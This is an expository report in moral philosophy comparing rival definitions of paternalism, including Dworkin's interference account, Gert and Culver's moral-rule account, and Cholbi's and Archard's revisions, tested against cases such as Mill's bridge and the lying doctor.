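# What makes an act paternalistic: the competing definitions

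## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Paternalism is, roughly, interference with a person for that person's own good. The word comes from the Latin *pater*, father. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, dates its spread to the late nineteenth century, when people used it mostly for the relationships between kings and subjects, factory owners and workers, and slaveholders and slaves. Moral philosophers no longer limit the term to hierarchical relationships. In their usage, a wife can be paternalistic towards her husband, and friends, hospitals and parliaments can be paternalistic too. Most of them think such treatment resembles how a parent treats a child, and they have argued for about fifty years about what the resemblance is.

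Here are three ordinary cases. A legislature makes motorcyclists wear helmets, to protect the riders. A doctor tells a patient with a fatal disease that he does not have it, because she thinks the truth would depress him. And a man asks a friend to help him build some shelves, and the friend says no: she has the time, but she thinks it would be good for him to learn carpentry, and she doesn't trust him to learn without a push. (The shelves are the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's example, which Begon, in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, retells.)

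Almost everybody counts the helmet law as paternalistic, but a minister might defend the same law as a way to save the health service money. Schramme (2015), in *New Perspectives on Paternalism and Health Care*, imagines politicians who defend a drug ban on similar grounds and so claim not to be paternalists. He adds that a hard-nosed opponent of paternalism won't care what they call the ban.

The doctor's lie is also a stock example, though the patient can do everything after the lie that he could do before it. Gerald Dworkin, whose analysis many later writers treat as standard, concedes in his chapter of Schramme's volume that such a lie might not infringe liberty. He also considers a doctor who lies because she is tired and wants to avoid a long discussion, but who would have lied anyway for the patient's sake. Her lie is not paternalistic if we go by her actual motive, but it is if we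 go by the reasons that would have led her to lie anyway.

The friend has not restricted or deceived anybody, and she was entitled to keep her afternoon. Shiffrin still calls her refusal paternalistic, so anyone who thinks paternalism must take away some liberty has to say that Shiffrin is wrong.

The parties to these disputes could agree on all the facts, including who did what, for which reason and with what result, and still disagree about whether the act was paternalistic. Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, asks what kind of disagreement this is. The parties might simply disagree about the definition, or they might really disagree about whether the act was legitimate and be expressing that as a dispute about the word.

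### The basic vocabulary

In this report, A is the one who may be acting paternalistically, and B is the one acted upon. A can be a person, an institution or a state, and B can be a whole population.

B's liberty is the range of options open to her. A limits it by removing options or making them more burdensome. Grill notes that no clear line separates a heavy enough burden from a ban.

B is autonomous when she runs her own life by her own judgment. A can violate her autonomy without blocking any choice. For example, a doctor might give blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids transfusions. He decides for her a matter on which she has firm views, though he doesn't block anything she is trying to do at that moment.

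B consents when she voluntarily gives A permission, either in words or by a silence that clearly means permission in the circumstances. Acting without her consent covers more than acting against her will, since she may not know that A is doing anything. The patient in the example never refused to let the doctor lie to him, because the question did not come up.

B's welfare is how well her life goes for her, including her health, survival, money and peace of mind. Philosophers disagree about whether something can be good for B if she sees no good in it. Paternalism is possible on either view, because people often fail to do what they themselves think best.

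A choice is voluntary to the degree that B knows the relevant facts, reasons tolerably well about them, and is calm and free of pressure, manipulation and compulsion. Hardly any real choice fully meets all these conditions, so Joel Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree in *Harm to Self* (1986), probably the most influential modern book on paternalism.

### Mill's bridge

Writers on paternalism keep returning to an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill holds that society may restrict a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good. He then considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thinks an official or anyone else may seize the man and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into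 the river.

Mill adds a limit that many retellings leave out. If the bridge is risky but the man might well get across, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger. The official should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The bridge example is also the usual way to explain the difference between soft and hard paternalism. In Dworkin's encyclopedia entry, the man speaks only Japanese, so shouting a warning would not help. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows the state of the bridge. If he knows and means to kill himself, the soft paternalist would let him proceed. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him even then.

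Feinberg's soft position reaches a little further than finding out. As Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg accepts the prevention of harm to B as a good reason for interference whenever her self-harming conduct is less than substantially voluntary. When her choice is voluntary enough, he gives that reason no weight as a ground for criminal prohibition. This leaves informed adults so free that Begon files soft paternalism under anti-paternalism, as its moderate form. (So the phrase "soft paternalism" names a way of interfering with people and also a doctrine against most interference with them, which does not help beginners.)

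Stopping a man from crossing a bridge he doesn't know is dangerous may not be paternalism at all. Begon thinks it surely is not if the point is to make certain that he knows the danger, and Grill notes that some definitions don't count soft paternalism as paternalism. Several arguments support this doubt.

Mill argues that the man loses no liberty, but this is true only if liberty means doing what one desires. If liberty means having options, the official has removed one that the man was already using.

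Grill reads Mill differently, as appealing to hypothetical consent. On this reading, the man would agree to being seized if he knew what the official knows, and people are often grateful for such rescues. But people routinely fail to foresee the full consequences of what they do, and Grill worries that appealing to what they would have agreed to if they had foreseen them would excuse far more interference than Mill could have accepted. Hypothetical consent is also not strictly consent, since the man has not agreed to anything.

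Feinberg gives a stronger reason. He argues that a choice B makes in ignorance may be as alien to her as one somebody else made. If so, A does not overrule B's own choice by blocking it, and we need no special account of liberty or imagined consent to explain why. But voluntariness comes in degrees, and whoever decides how much is enough also decides how much interference avoids being called paternalism. Begon observes that a soft paternalist can defend stopping people to check on them, and even general bans on activities that people often take up without enough thought. And if A concludes that a choice cannot have been voluntary merely because it was so foolish, then, as Grill says, A is imposing his own standards of reasonableness on B, which is certainly paternalistic. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, similarly argues that Feinberg himself stretched the definition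 of soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are properly hard.

Some people would rather make their own mistakes. Begon quotes Arneson on people whose settled values include impulsiveness and a dislike of careful deliberation. Such a person might resent being stopped even at the bridge, or at least at a less deadly one, and it is not obvious that she would be misusing the word if she called this paternalistic.

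Writers use the labels "soft" and "hard" in different ways. Some economists call paternalism soft when the interference is mild, regardless of what B knows. Other writers call it soft when A helps B towards goals that she has set for herself. Dworkin calls that idea weak paternalism. A weak paternalist would make a driver wear a seatbelt if she really does prefer safety to convenience, whereas a strong paternalist would make a rider wear a helmet even if she really does prefer the wind in her hair. Yet Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, treats "weak" and "strong" as synonyms of "soft" and "hard". He advises writers never to use "paternalism" without an adjective, because they may otherwise endorse a policy in the belief that it is soft when it is hard. That is sensible, but an adjective is little help to people who disagree about what "paternalism" means.

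### What counts as a good definition

Philosophers defend their definitions of paternalism against rivals, which they would not need to do if they were only announcing how they intend to use the word. They appeal to roughly three considerations.

One test of a definition is whether it fits the clear cases. It should include a helmet law passed purely for the riders' sake and exclude the theft of a bicycle, which is Dworkin's example of an interference with autonomy that nobody would call paternalistic. But usage constrains a definition only loosely. Dworkin thinks the ordinary word may be too imprecise for careful moral argument, and there are few clear cases. Speakers disagree about whether the shelves case is paternalistic, so appealing to usage won't settle it.

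Many hold that a definition should also leave the moral question open. Dworkin calls the failure to do so a "definitional stop", a phrase he borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If terrorism means the morally illegitimate use of violence on innocent people, then it is illegitimate by definition, and nobody can ask whether it is ever legitimate. Likewise, if A acts paternalistically only when he wrongs B, a supporter of the helmet law cannot say that the law is both paternalistic and justified. He has to deny that it is paternalistic, and a dispute about whether the law is justified becomes a dispute about a word. Pope thinks this has happened. He writes that over some thirty years, disagreements about the definition often masked disagreements about which restrictions are permissible.

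A definition can include a moral verdict and still be useful. "Murder" means wrongful killing, but people can still ask whether a particular killing was murder. Philosophers therefore disagree over whether to use a moralised definition of paternalism, which requires that A does something wrong (or wrong unless he can justify it), or a neutral one, which does not.

A definition can also be judged by whether it picks out anything worth caring about. Shiffrin presses this point hardest. She wants a conception that makes sense of the conviction that paternalism matters, and she objects to definitions that distinguish two acts when the person affected would have the same complaint about both. Grill, in *The Normative Core of Paternalism* (2007), starts from the related premise that, because people usually reject paternalism, absolutely or with conditions, a useful definition should let them state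 and assess the different forms of that rejection.

Grill therefore proposes applying the word to an act taken together with one of the reasons for it, whereas most writers apply it to the act alone. Acts tend to have several reasons behind them. A ban on drunk driving, for example, protects both the drunk driver and everybody else on the road. Grill would call the ban paternalistic when it is taken together with the driver's own good, but not when it is taken together with the safety of others. The same analysis would apply to the helmet law that the minister defended on grounds of cost.

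These considerations conflict. A definition that closely follows people's objections will tend to include their moral views. Grill warns in his encyclopedia article that a strictly neutral definition will very likely cover some acts that no anti-paternalist objects to and miss others that anti-paternalists do object to.

Dworkin suggests choosing whichever analysis is most useful for the problem at hand. We might use one for doctors and patients and another for whether the state should ban unhealthy foods. A doctor works mostly through what she says and leaves unsaid, so a definition that mentions only liberty is likely to miss much of what patients complain about. A food ban restricts options for millions of people at once, and the pressing question is whether it protects people who eat the foods from themselves or protects somebody else. For that purpose, Dworkin would reject any definition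 broad enough to count protecting third parties as paternalism, since it would blur this distinction. He grants that rejecting it shows only that the wider class needs another term.

The suggestion does not settle the dispute, though. If the patient and the eater have the same grievance, that somebody has taken over a decision that was theirs, then two separate analyses would hide what a theory of paternalism ought to explain. Much of the dispute between the rival definitions is about whether they do have the same grievance.

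### The main families of definition

On an interference account, of which Dworkin's is the best known, to act paternalistically A must limit B's liberty or autonomy without her consent and for her own good. Bernard Gert and Charles Culver instead require that A, in acting for B's benefit, break a moral rule or do something else that needs moral justification. On Shiffrin's substitution account, A need not aim at B's good, but he must substitute his own judgment or agency for B's, believing his to be superior, in a matter that is B's to control. Jonathan Quong's judgmental account requires that A aim to benefit B, but not that he interfere with her, and he must be moved by a negative judgment about her ability to secure the benefit herself. On a concern account, A overrides or bypasses B's agency out of care for her.

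## Paternalism as interference with liberty or autonomy

### From coercion to autonomy

In a 1972 paper about Mill, Dworkin defined paternalism as interference with a person's liberty of action that is justified by reasons referring exclusively to that person's welfare, good, happiness, needs, interests or values. Dworkin calls the person interfered with "the person being coerced", and most of the paper's examples are laws with penalties. The examples include helmet laws, laws against suicide, gambling and duelling, laws against swimming at a public beach when no lifeguard is on duty, and laws that make people put part of their income into a pension.

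The word "coerced" fits some of Dworkin's own examples awkwardly. One is the rule that courts will not uphold a contract in which a man sells himself into permanent slavery. This rule doesn't threaten the man with anything. He can sign the contract, but it won't bind him. A philosophy of law handout published by MIT OpenCourseWare asks whether such rules involve coercion, and whether giving blood to an unconscious patient does.

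Dworkin later dropped the word. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, A acts paternalistically towards B by doing or omitting something when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with B's liberty or autonomy.
2. A does this without B's consent.
3. A does it only because A believes it will improve B's welfare, or in some way promote B's interests, values or good.

These are the interference condition, the consent condition and the own-good condition.

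Adding autonomy to the definition makes it cover a doctor who lies to her patient, and adding omissions extends it to one who only keeps quiet. Dworkin now counts lying as a clear case of interference, along with threatening bodily compulsion, imposing requirements, and withholding information that the person has a right to have.

The absence of consent used to be implicit, since we don't normally say that A coerced B into something B had asked for. The 1972 paper does discuss Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later begs for release. Dworkin thinks the crew have Odysseus's genuine consent, and he contrasts them with legislators who pass paternalistic laws.

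A less visible change concerns A's reasons. The 1972 definition looks to the reasons that justify the interference, while the later one looks to what A believes and acts on. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a helmet law on the ground that injured riders might become public charges. Going by the court's justification, the law is not paternalistic. Going by the legislature's beliefs, it may well be. (The word "only" in the own-good condition also makes trouble whenever A has more than one reason.)

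In 1972 Dworkin also considered a shorter formula, on which paternalism is the use of coercion to achieve a good that B does not recognise as a good. This formula rightly excludes laws that help people get what they already want. Suppose all the workers in a trade want a forty-hour week, but each would gain by working longer while the others stop at forty. They may need a law to hold one another to the limit, and such a law gives effect to their judgment rather than overruling it. Dworkin thinks the formula captures the heart of Mill's complaint, but he doesn't adopt it, because most motorcyclists do recognise an uninjured head as a good. They care more about riding without a helmet, or they underestimate the risk.

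### The case for the interference account

People who complain about paternalistic government mostly object to laws that stop them from doing things, and the interference account fits those laws well. It also sensibly excludes some laws that critics wrongly call paternalistic, such as a law that makes lenders state the true rate of interest. Dworkin says that the borrower loses no liberty under such a law unless we "stretch a point beyond good sense" and count his liberty to borrow in ignorance of the rate. A legal maximum on interest does restrict his liberty, because it stops him from taking a loan that he would have accepted with full information. On the interference account, the two laws differ even if the same legislators support both out of the same low opinion of borrowers.

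The account is also relatively easy to apply, because we can find out whether a council has closed a beach without knowing what the councillors think of swimmers. The own-good condition still requires us to know their reasons before we can call the closure paternalistic. But where there was no interference, we can dismiss the charge without asking about motives, which helps when A is a legislature of several hundred people.

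Adding autonomy to the account reduces this advantage. Nobody can simply observe whether a doctor withheld information that her patient had a right to have. Dworkin accepts that the concept is not purely descriptive if we must settle such a moral question before applying the definition.

The best argument for the account may be that it explains why A has to defend herself at all. Mill reasons, on Dworkin's reconstruction, that restraint is an evil, so whoever proposes it has the burden of proof. If paternalism always involves interference, then A always owes B a justification, however kind her intentions. Dworkin points out in the encyclopedia that the definition can also be read as putting the burden on whoever objects, since A is trying to do B some good. Mill places the burden on the objector if B is a child, but on A if B is an adult of sound mind.

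This explanation isn't specific to paternalism, since taking options away from adults needs a reason whatever the purpose. That keeps the account simple, but B's complaint often seems to be about more than having fewer options. Dworkin's own reading of Mill suggests as much. He finds an argument in *On Liberty* that interfering with people for their own good usually does more harm than good, which he thinks supports only a presumption against paternalism. He also finds the idea that choosing is valuable even when one chooses unwisely, and that coercing a person for her own good therefore denies her standing as an independent agent. But if coercion is wrong because it denies her that standing, A may be able to deny it without coercing her.

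### Three acts that seem to interfere with nothing

Dworkin himself supplies two of the standard counterexamples and leaves one of them open. In that one, a wife hides her sleeping pills because she fears her husband will use them to kill himself. She acts for his sake and without his consent, so the only doubt is whether she interferes with his liberty or autonomy, since the pills are hers and he had no right to them.

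A defender of the account could reply that a person's liberty depends on which options are open to them, whoever owns the things involved. The husband has lost an option he had yesterday, so on this view all three conditions hold. But people constantly reduce each other's options in this sense, for example by locking their cars or using up shared groceries.

The defender could instead say that the wife is just being careful with her own medicine, and that this isn't paternalism. Then whether she acts paternalistically depends on who owns the pills. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, mentions someone who locks away a gloomy friend's brandy and firearms as an example of paternalism that may be entirely right. The brandy and firearms belong to the friend, so this is clearly interference, as it would be if the wife had hidden her husband's pills instead of her own.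 But her worry and her precaution are the same in either case, so it is hard to believe that only hiding his pills would be paternalistic.

Dworkin's other case involves a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money. He leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's best interests. The child has no legal claim on the inheritance. Dworkin says this does not seem to interfere with the child's liberty, or with his autonomy on most conceptions of autonomy. The case is therefore harder for the account than the pills, which the husband could reach before his wife moved them, whereas the child never had the money.

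The child has lost something compared with the position he would have been in if his father had trusted him. But if that loss counts as interference with his liberty, then a father who leaves everything to charity also interferes with his children's liberty, and so does anyone who gives a smaller present than he might have given.

Dworkin's 1972 paper suggests a better reply. He sets aside subsidies that the state pays in goods because it thinks the recipients would waste cash, saying that they are defended on paternalistic grounds but do not interfere with liberty. The father could likewise have a paternalistic reason for an act that is not itself paternalistic. This reply is consistent and keeps the interference condition intact. It would not satisfy the child to learn that only the reason was paternalistic, since he will still have to ask his sibling for money for years because his father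 thought him incompetent.

The third case is Fox's. Angus has decided to quit smoking. He has failed before, and he tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand, especially in the first week. His brother Malcolm knows this, so he goes round the local shops first thing every morning and buys every carton of that brand. Fox says Malcolm violates no right or liberty of Angus's and may even add to his overall freedom by helping him do what he prefers on reflection. Fox still calls this clearly paternalistic, because Malcolm doesn't trust Angus to keep to his decision and bypasses his judgment when he could have talked to him.

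The point about added freedom barely weakens the interference account. A helmet law may also give riders more freedom in the long run by keeping them alive, but it restricts them now. A defender of the account can say that Malcolm removed an option, buying that brand nearby, without Angus's consent and for Angus's good.

But suppose a visitor who smoked heavily had bought the cartons for himself. Angus would have the same options as when Malcolm bought them, yet he would hardly say that the visitor had interfered with him. Malcolm's reason for buying the cartons therefore seems to be what makes his purchase look like interference, and the account already has a separate condition for reasons.

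Appealing to autonomy may help the defender. Angus decided to quit, but Malcolm has taken over deciding how. (If Angus had asked his brother to buy up the cigarettes, he would be in Odysseus's position, and the consent condition would fail.) Fox himself thinks the most important worry about paternalistic acts is that they intrude into people's "spheres of autonomous agency", and a defender could fairly say that such intrusion is what interference with autonomy means. This is probably the best reply to the case, but it needs an account of autonomy on which Malcolm can intrude on Angus's autonomy by buying up cigarettes.

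### Too narrow or too broad

All these replies raise the question of what counts as "interference". On a narrow reading, A interferes with B only if A forces or threatens B, or blocks something B was entitled to do. Then the wife, the father and Malcolm do not act paternalistically, and perhaps the lying doctor doesn't either.

Many writers therefore prefer a broad reading. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) requires that A limit B's liberty or interfere with B's decision-making, which he means to cover misinformation and manipulation generally. He contrasts this with Dworkin's early definition, which mentioned only liberty of action. The broader definition covers the lying doctor, who corrupts the information her patient uses to decide. It doesn't obviously cover the father, since his child has less money but can still make decisions as well as before.

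A broad reading must also define "interferes" more narrowly than "influences", and it isn't clear how. If a friend talks B out of a bad investment, she affects B's decision-making, but most people would not call that interference. An employer who matches his workers' pension contributions influences what they do with their wages, though he has only added an option. The MIT handout lists matched contributions among its test cases for the claim that paternalism always limits freedom or autonomy.

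If nearly every act that affects B counts as interference, the interference condition excludes almost nothing, so A's reasons and B's lack of consent determine which acts are paternalistic. Those two conditions do exclude absurd cases, such as theft, since a thief doesn't interfere with his victim for the victim's good. But the account no longer explains why A owes B a justification. Nobody needs to justify buying cigarettes from a shop, so if Malcolm's interference amounts to no more than that, it can't explain why he should have to justify himself to Angus.

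### Cholbi's repair: rational powers

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, finds two answers in Mill to the question of what A interferes with when she acts paternalistically. The first is B's liberty of action. The second is B's rational will, meaning her capacity to choose and act for reasons she accepts. Mill suggests this second answer when he allows us to reason with B, persuade her or entreat her, but not to compel her. On Cholbi's view, a limit on B's liberty is paternalistic only when, and because, it also intrudes on her rational will without her authorisation. A must also think her own judgment or competence in the matter better than B's.

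Cholbi divides the rational will into three powers. Recognition is the power to see something as at least minimally worth choosing. He borrows the example of a person who wants to turn on every radio she comes across, a goal most of us see no point in. Discrimination is the power to select, from the things that seem worth choosing, the ones to pursue. Satisfaction is the power to carry out what one has selected.

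His main example is a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult son not to drink. She could try to keep him from thinking about alcohol at all, by taking him only to restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel when advertisements for it come on, and steering him away from friends who drink. This would intrude on his power of recognition. She could exaggerate the dangers of drinking, which would intrude on his power of discrimination. Or, if he had already decided not to drink, she could hide from him that a hard-drinking friend had called to invite him to a bar, which would intrude only on his power of satisfaction.

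Cholbi makes all three methods involve deceit so that any moral difference between them must come from something else. He thinks the censorship is the most objectionable and the concealed invitation the least. The options the son recognises as worth choosing determine what he chooses between, and his choice determines what he then has to carry out. So the earlier his mother intervenes in this sequence, the more of his agency she takes over and the more mistrust of him she shows. The ranking holds only when the methods serve the same end and other things are equal. Tying somebody to a chair to keep her from a dessert may well be worse overall than misleading her about how good it tastes, even though Cholbi considers the lie more objectionable as paternalism.

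This view gives a principled reason not to count the friend who talks B out of the investment as paternalistic. The friend appeals to B's rational powers and leaves B to use them, at least if she argues fairly and gives B time to think. The view also explains why consent matters, since when B consents, A acts on B's own judgment instead of replacing it. It covers omissions too, because A can steer B's choice by keeping information from her.

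Malcolm's case fits Cholbi's account. Angus has chosen his end, and Malcolm intrudes on his power to carry it out, which makes this fairly mild paternalism. The wife who hides her pills also intrudes on her husband's power of satisfaction, if he has resolved to die. But if his illness has destroyed his rational powers, she has nothing to intrude on, and Cholbi would not classify her act as paternalistic, though he would still ask her to justify it.

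The father's case is more difficult because his child can recognise, choose and pursue ends just as before. Cholbi's treatment of offers may show how he would respond. He holds that A acts paternalistically if she thinks B less rational than herself and bribes B to do something for B's own good. He admits that the bribe does not circumvent B's will, but objects that A gives B a reason unconnected with the merits of the act, when respect required persuading B on the merits. One could say something similar about a father who arranges his child's finances and never discusses them with the child. But then A can be paternalistic without intruding on any of the three powers, merely by failing to engage them. The question of how much counts as interference seems to return as the question of how much counts as engagement. It is unclear, for example, whether every prize for giving up smoking is a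 failure of respect.

### Van Oosterum's objections

In *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, Van Oosterum uses Derek Parfit's work on personal identity to criticise Cholbi's ranking. Parfit held that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees. Suppose the alcoholic's son takes up drinking, and fifty years later he is ill, depressed and barely connected in character to the young man who started. The young man's choice then begins to look like harm to somebody else, and his mother may not be wrong to prevent it, even by the censorship that Cholbi ranks as the most objectionable method.

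An obvious answer is that if the old man really is like another person, his mother is protecting a third party and isn't acting paternalistically. Van Oosterum replies that she can be acting for both of them, and that an act with mixed reasons can still be paternalistic. That seems right, but to the extent that the mother acts for the old man as she would for a stranger, we can learn little from her act about how wrong paternalism is.

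The other objection doesn't depend on views about identity. A Jehovah's Witness refuses a transfusion that he doesn't need to survive. A doctor could hypnotise him so that he never thinks about transfusions, or so that he lies paralysed and can't escape. The first method intrudes on recognition and the second only on satisfaction, so Cholbi's ranking implies that the first is worse. Van Oosterum finds the paralysis more repellent, or at least no less so. Some of that reaction may be horror at lying helpless during a medical procedure, as van Oosterum allows. But the example holds the end fixed, as the ranking requires, and both methods use hypnosis. It suggests that how much the refusal means to the man matters more than which of his powers the doctor intrudes on.

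Van Oosterum thinks that Cholbi can account for much of this by treating such facts as modifiers, which strengthen or weaken a reason without being reasons themselves. For instance, a half-price offer strengthens a coffee drinker's reason to visit a café, but gives no reason to somebody who dislikes coffee. Similarly, how much the refusal matters to the Witness could strengthen the reason against overriding it, and the damage to the son's future self could weaken the reason against interfering with him.

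These objections concern how wrong various paternalistic acts are, and they have little effect on Cholbi's view of which acts are paternalistic. They matter to anyone who wants a neutral definition, because Cholbi explains what paternalism is by saying what makes it wrong. He grants that his characterisation is not morally neutral, but thinks it is fair because it also mentions the good that A does when she succeeds. On his view, a defender of the helmet law can accept the definition and argue that the benefit outweighs the wrong. This does not accommodate a defender who thinks the law is paternalistic but not wrong in any way.

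## Paternalism as breaking a moral rule, and definitions that avoid moral terms

Forty years before Cholbi built a moral verdict into his definition, the philosopher Bernard Gert and the psychiatrist Charles Culver had brought morality in by another route. In *Paternalistic Behavior* (1976) they drop the interference condition and ask whether A is breaking a moral rule. On their definition, A acts paternalistically towards B if and only if A's behaviour correctly indicates that A believes five things:

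1. His action is for B's good.
2. He is qualified to act on B's behalf.
3. His action violates a moral rule with regard to B, or will require him to violate one.
4. He is justified in acting for B independently of B's free and informed consent, whether past, present or just about to come.
5. B believes, perhaps wrongly, that B generally knows what is good for B.

The moral rules in question are familiar prohibitions, such as those against killing, causing pain, taking away someone's freedom, deceiving and breaking promises.

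The fourth condition matters in Mill's bridge example. The official isn't acting paternalistically if he seizes the man only because he expects the man to thank him a moment later, since he is then relying on consent that is about to come. He may be acting paternalistically if he would seize the man whatever the man was going to say. The fifth condition excludes babies and people in a coma, because they have no opinion about whether they know what is good for them. A ten-year-old who is certain that he doesn't need a dentist does have such an opinion, so his parents can treat him paternalistically, and nearly everyone will think they should.

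### What the moral rule adds

The third condition plays the same role as interference in Dworkin's definition, but it handles lies much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a physician who tells a widow that her husband died instantly when his car went off a bridge. In fact he drowned horribly. The widow isn't deciding anything that depends on how he died, so it is hard to say that the physician has limited her liberty, and not much easier to say that he has limited her autonomy. But he has plainly deceived her for her own sake.

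The clause about what an action "will require" covers cases like the blood transfusion. The Jehovah's Witness is unconscious when the doctor gives him blood, so the doctor neither deceives him nor hurts him at that moment. But the doctor already knows he will have to either hide the transfusion from the patient when he wakes up or tell him and cause him great distress.

A more cautious reform would keep interference in the definition and count deceit as a way of interfering. Halper does roughly this in *The Double Edged Sword*, an article about policy towards the old. He describes paternalism as a claim by those in authority to a right to interfere "coercively or deceptively" with an ordinary citizen for the citizen's own good, and cites Gert and Culver. This covers the widow if deceiving her counts as interfering with her, but it doesn't explain what coercion and deceit have in common or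 whether anything else belongs with them. Suppose a man promises to lend his sister money for a business and then refuses because he has decided that the business will make her miserable. If he meant the promise when he made it, he has neither coerced nor deceived her. Gert and Culver can say that he broke a promise to her for her own good, and that breaking a promise, like lying or using force, is something one may not do to people without a good reason.

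Their definition is attractive mainly because breaking a moral rule clearly requires a justification. The interference account had trouble explaining why A owes B a justification when the interference is as slight as buying cigarettes from a shop.

### Does the definition prejudge the moral question?

Fox rejects moralised definitions, giving Gert and Culver's as his example, because it seems plausible that paternalism is sometimes justified. That is not enough to reject Gert and Culver's definition, because breaking a moral rule can be right, as when someone lies to a would-be murderer about where his victim is hiding. Gert and Culver think paternalism can be justified in the same way. Pope, following Feinberg, lists them among the philosophers who defend hard paternalism by appeal to the good it does.

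A better version of the objection is that their definition makes paternalism wrong *unless* justified. Under it, a legislator who calls a helmet law paternalistic concedes that the law breaks a moral rule, so she can't consistently add that it is no more objectionable than street lighting. Cholbi's definition also rules out her position.

They could answer that hardly anyone would mind conceding this. Begon observes that even committed opponents of paternalism argue only that it is *presumptively* impermissible, and many supporters of seatbelt laws would accept that such laws need a reason. This answer is weak, because wide agreement with a claim doesn't make it part of the word's meaning. Almost everyone accepts that smoking is unhealthy, but "smoking" doesn't mean "unhealthily inhaling smoke".

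I think their best reply would be that all five conditions describe what A believes. To apply them, an observer has to find out whether *A* thinks he is breaking a moral rule, but doesn't need a view on whether the rule is good or whether A really broke it. In that respect, the definition is no more moralised than a definition of guilt as the belief that one has done wrong.

The problem with this reply is that A does not count as a paternalist if he sees nothing in his conduct that needs excusing. Pope quotes a remark by Hoffmaster (1980) that people fail to recognise many instances of medical paternalism simply because they are so obviously justified. If observers miss these cases, the doctors presumably do too. A doctor who has kept diagnoses from patients for thirty years and regards this as ordinary kindness may not believe that he is violating any moral rule, yet he is a very clear case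 of a paternalist. In later versions Gert and Culver ask whether A recognises, *or should recognise*, that his act is of a kind that needs moral justification. This change makes the doctor count as a paternalist, but it requires the observer to make a moral judgment about what A should have recognised.

So the definition can avoid moral judgments by the observer, or it can include complacent paternalists, but it seems unable to do both.

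Cases like Malcolm's, where A buys up the cigarettes that would tempt B, raise a different difficulty, because buying cigarettes breaks no moral rule. Gert and Culver could deny that Malcolm acts paternalistically and say that only his attitude makes him look paternalistic. Or they could use the clause about what his action will require, and argue that Angus will eventually ask why every shop is out of his brand, and Malcolm will have to lie to him or upset him. I doubt that this helps. Malcolm might never be asked, and if he is, he might admit what he did and find his brother amused. It would be odd for his purchase to be paternalistic only if Angus takes the news badly.

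### Archard's definition and Bullock's revision

David Archard tried to do without moral rules. On the definition he gives in *Paternalism defined* (1990), A behaves paternalistically towards B when

1. A aims to bring it about that B's choice, or B's opportunity to choose, is denied or diminished in some matter that concerns B's good;
2. A's main reason is A's belief that this will promote B's good; and
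3. A discounts B's belief that it will not.

Archard's definition does not require that A violate, infringe or owe anything. Its second condition also improves on Dworkin's, which required A to act *only* for B's good. A minister who wants riders to wear helmets mainly to protect them, but also to reduce hospital spending, satisfies Archard's condition but not Dworkin's.

Malcolm easily satisfies Archard's first two conditions. The third is harder to satisfy, since Angus wants to stop smoking and might well agree that empty shelves are good for him. He would resent not being asked. More generally, people can object to interference while agreeing that it does them good, and then there is no contrary belief for A to discount. The same problem arises when B doesn't know what A is doing. The patient whose doctor lies to him that he is healthy has no belief about whether the lie benefits him,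 because he doesn't know that it is a lie.

(The lie causes trouble for the first condition too. The doctor aims to keep her patient cheerful. Her lie may well cost him the chance to decide how to spend his last months, but that isn't what she is aiming at, and if somebody pointed it out she might be sorry.)

Emma Bullock, in *A Normatively Neutral Definition of Paternalism* (2015), likewise concludes that Archard's definition leaves out some clear instances, and she refines all three of his conditions. Like Archard, she wants a definition that is neutral between people who are drawn to paternalism and people who are repelled by it. She thinks it should also explain why paternalism is morally significant, and that both purely descriptive and morally charged definitions fail.

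In her doctoral thesis, *Informed consent and justified hard paternalism* (2012), Bullock argues that doctors are justified in acting paternalistically when a patient's consent or refusal conflicts with the patient's best interests. With a morally neutral definition, opponents who think it wrong to override a competent patient can agree with her that the doctor acts paternalistically, then debate whether the doctor is justified.

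Ryan (2015), in *Paternalism: An Analysis*, proposes a condition that would repair Archard's third, namely that A acts *irrespective* of what A believes B's wishes to be. Malcolm meets this condition if he would have bought the cigarettes whatever he thought Angus wanted, and the doctor meets it if she would have lied whatever she thought her patient wanted. The condition also settles whether B's consent matters when A doesn't know about it, a question Dworkin raises but leaves open in his encyclopedia entry. By Ryan's condition, such consent makes no difference, because A is equally indifferent to B's wishes with or without it.

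### Whether the neutral terms are really neutral

Dworkin advises trying to define a concept in non-normative terms first, and accepting a normative definition only if that attempt fails to capture the relevant phenomena. Judged by its wording, Archard's definition seems to be a successful non-normative one, but the wording is difficult to apply.

Whether A's act "diminishes" B's choice depends on the situation we compare it with, so the definition has to specify that situation. Suppose a grandmother has always kept a tin of biscuits on her kitchen table, and she stops when her adult grandson develops diabetes, although he thinks he can control himself around them. He has fewer options in her kitchen than he had last month, so if we measure from then, she counts as a paternalist, and we need no moral judgment to reach that result. She doesn't count as one if we measure from what he is entitled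 to, since he never had a right to her biscuits, but then we have to make a moral judgment about his entitlements.

A supporter of neutral definitions can choose the first option more easily than Dworkin could. On Dworkin's account, interference is supposed to explain why A needs a justification, and it is hard to believe that the grandmother needs one. The supporter of a neutral definition has much less to defend, because they claim only that she is acting paternalistically and can add that this may be entirely innocent.

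Dworkin's own example of interference, withholding information that a person has a right to have, is harder to put into neutral terms. Simply deleting the reference to a right would make the example too broad. It would then include a doctor who doesn't mention a one-in-a-million side effect because she doesn't want to worry her patient, and a teacher who doesn't tell a student exactly how little talent he has. Almost all tactful people would count as interfering with someone at times.

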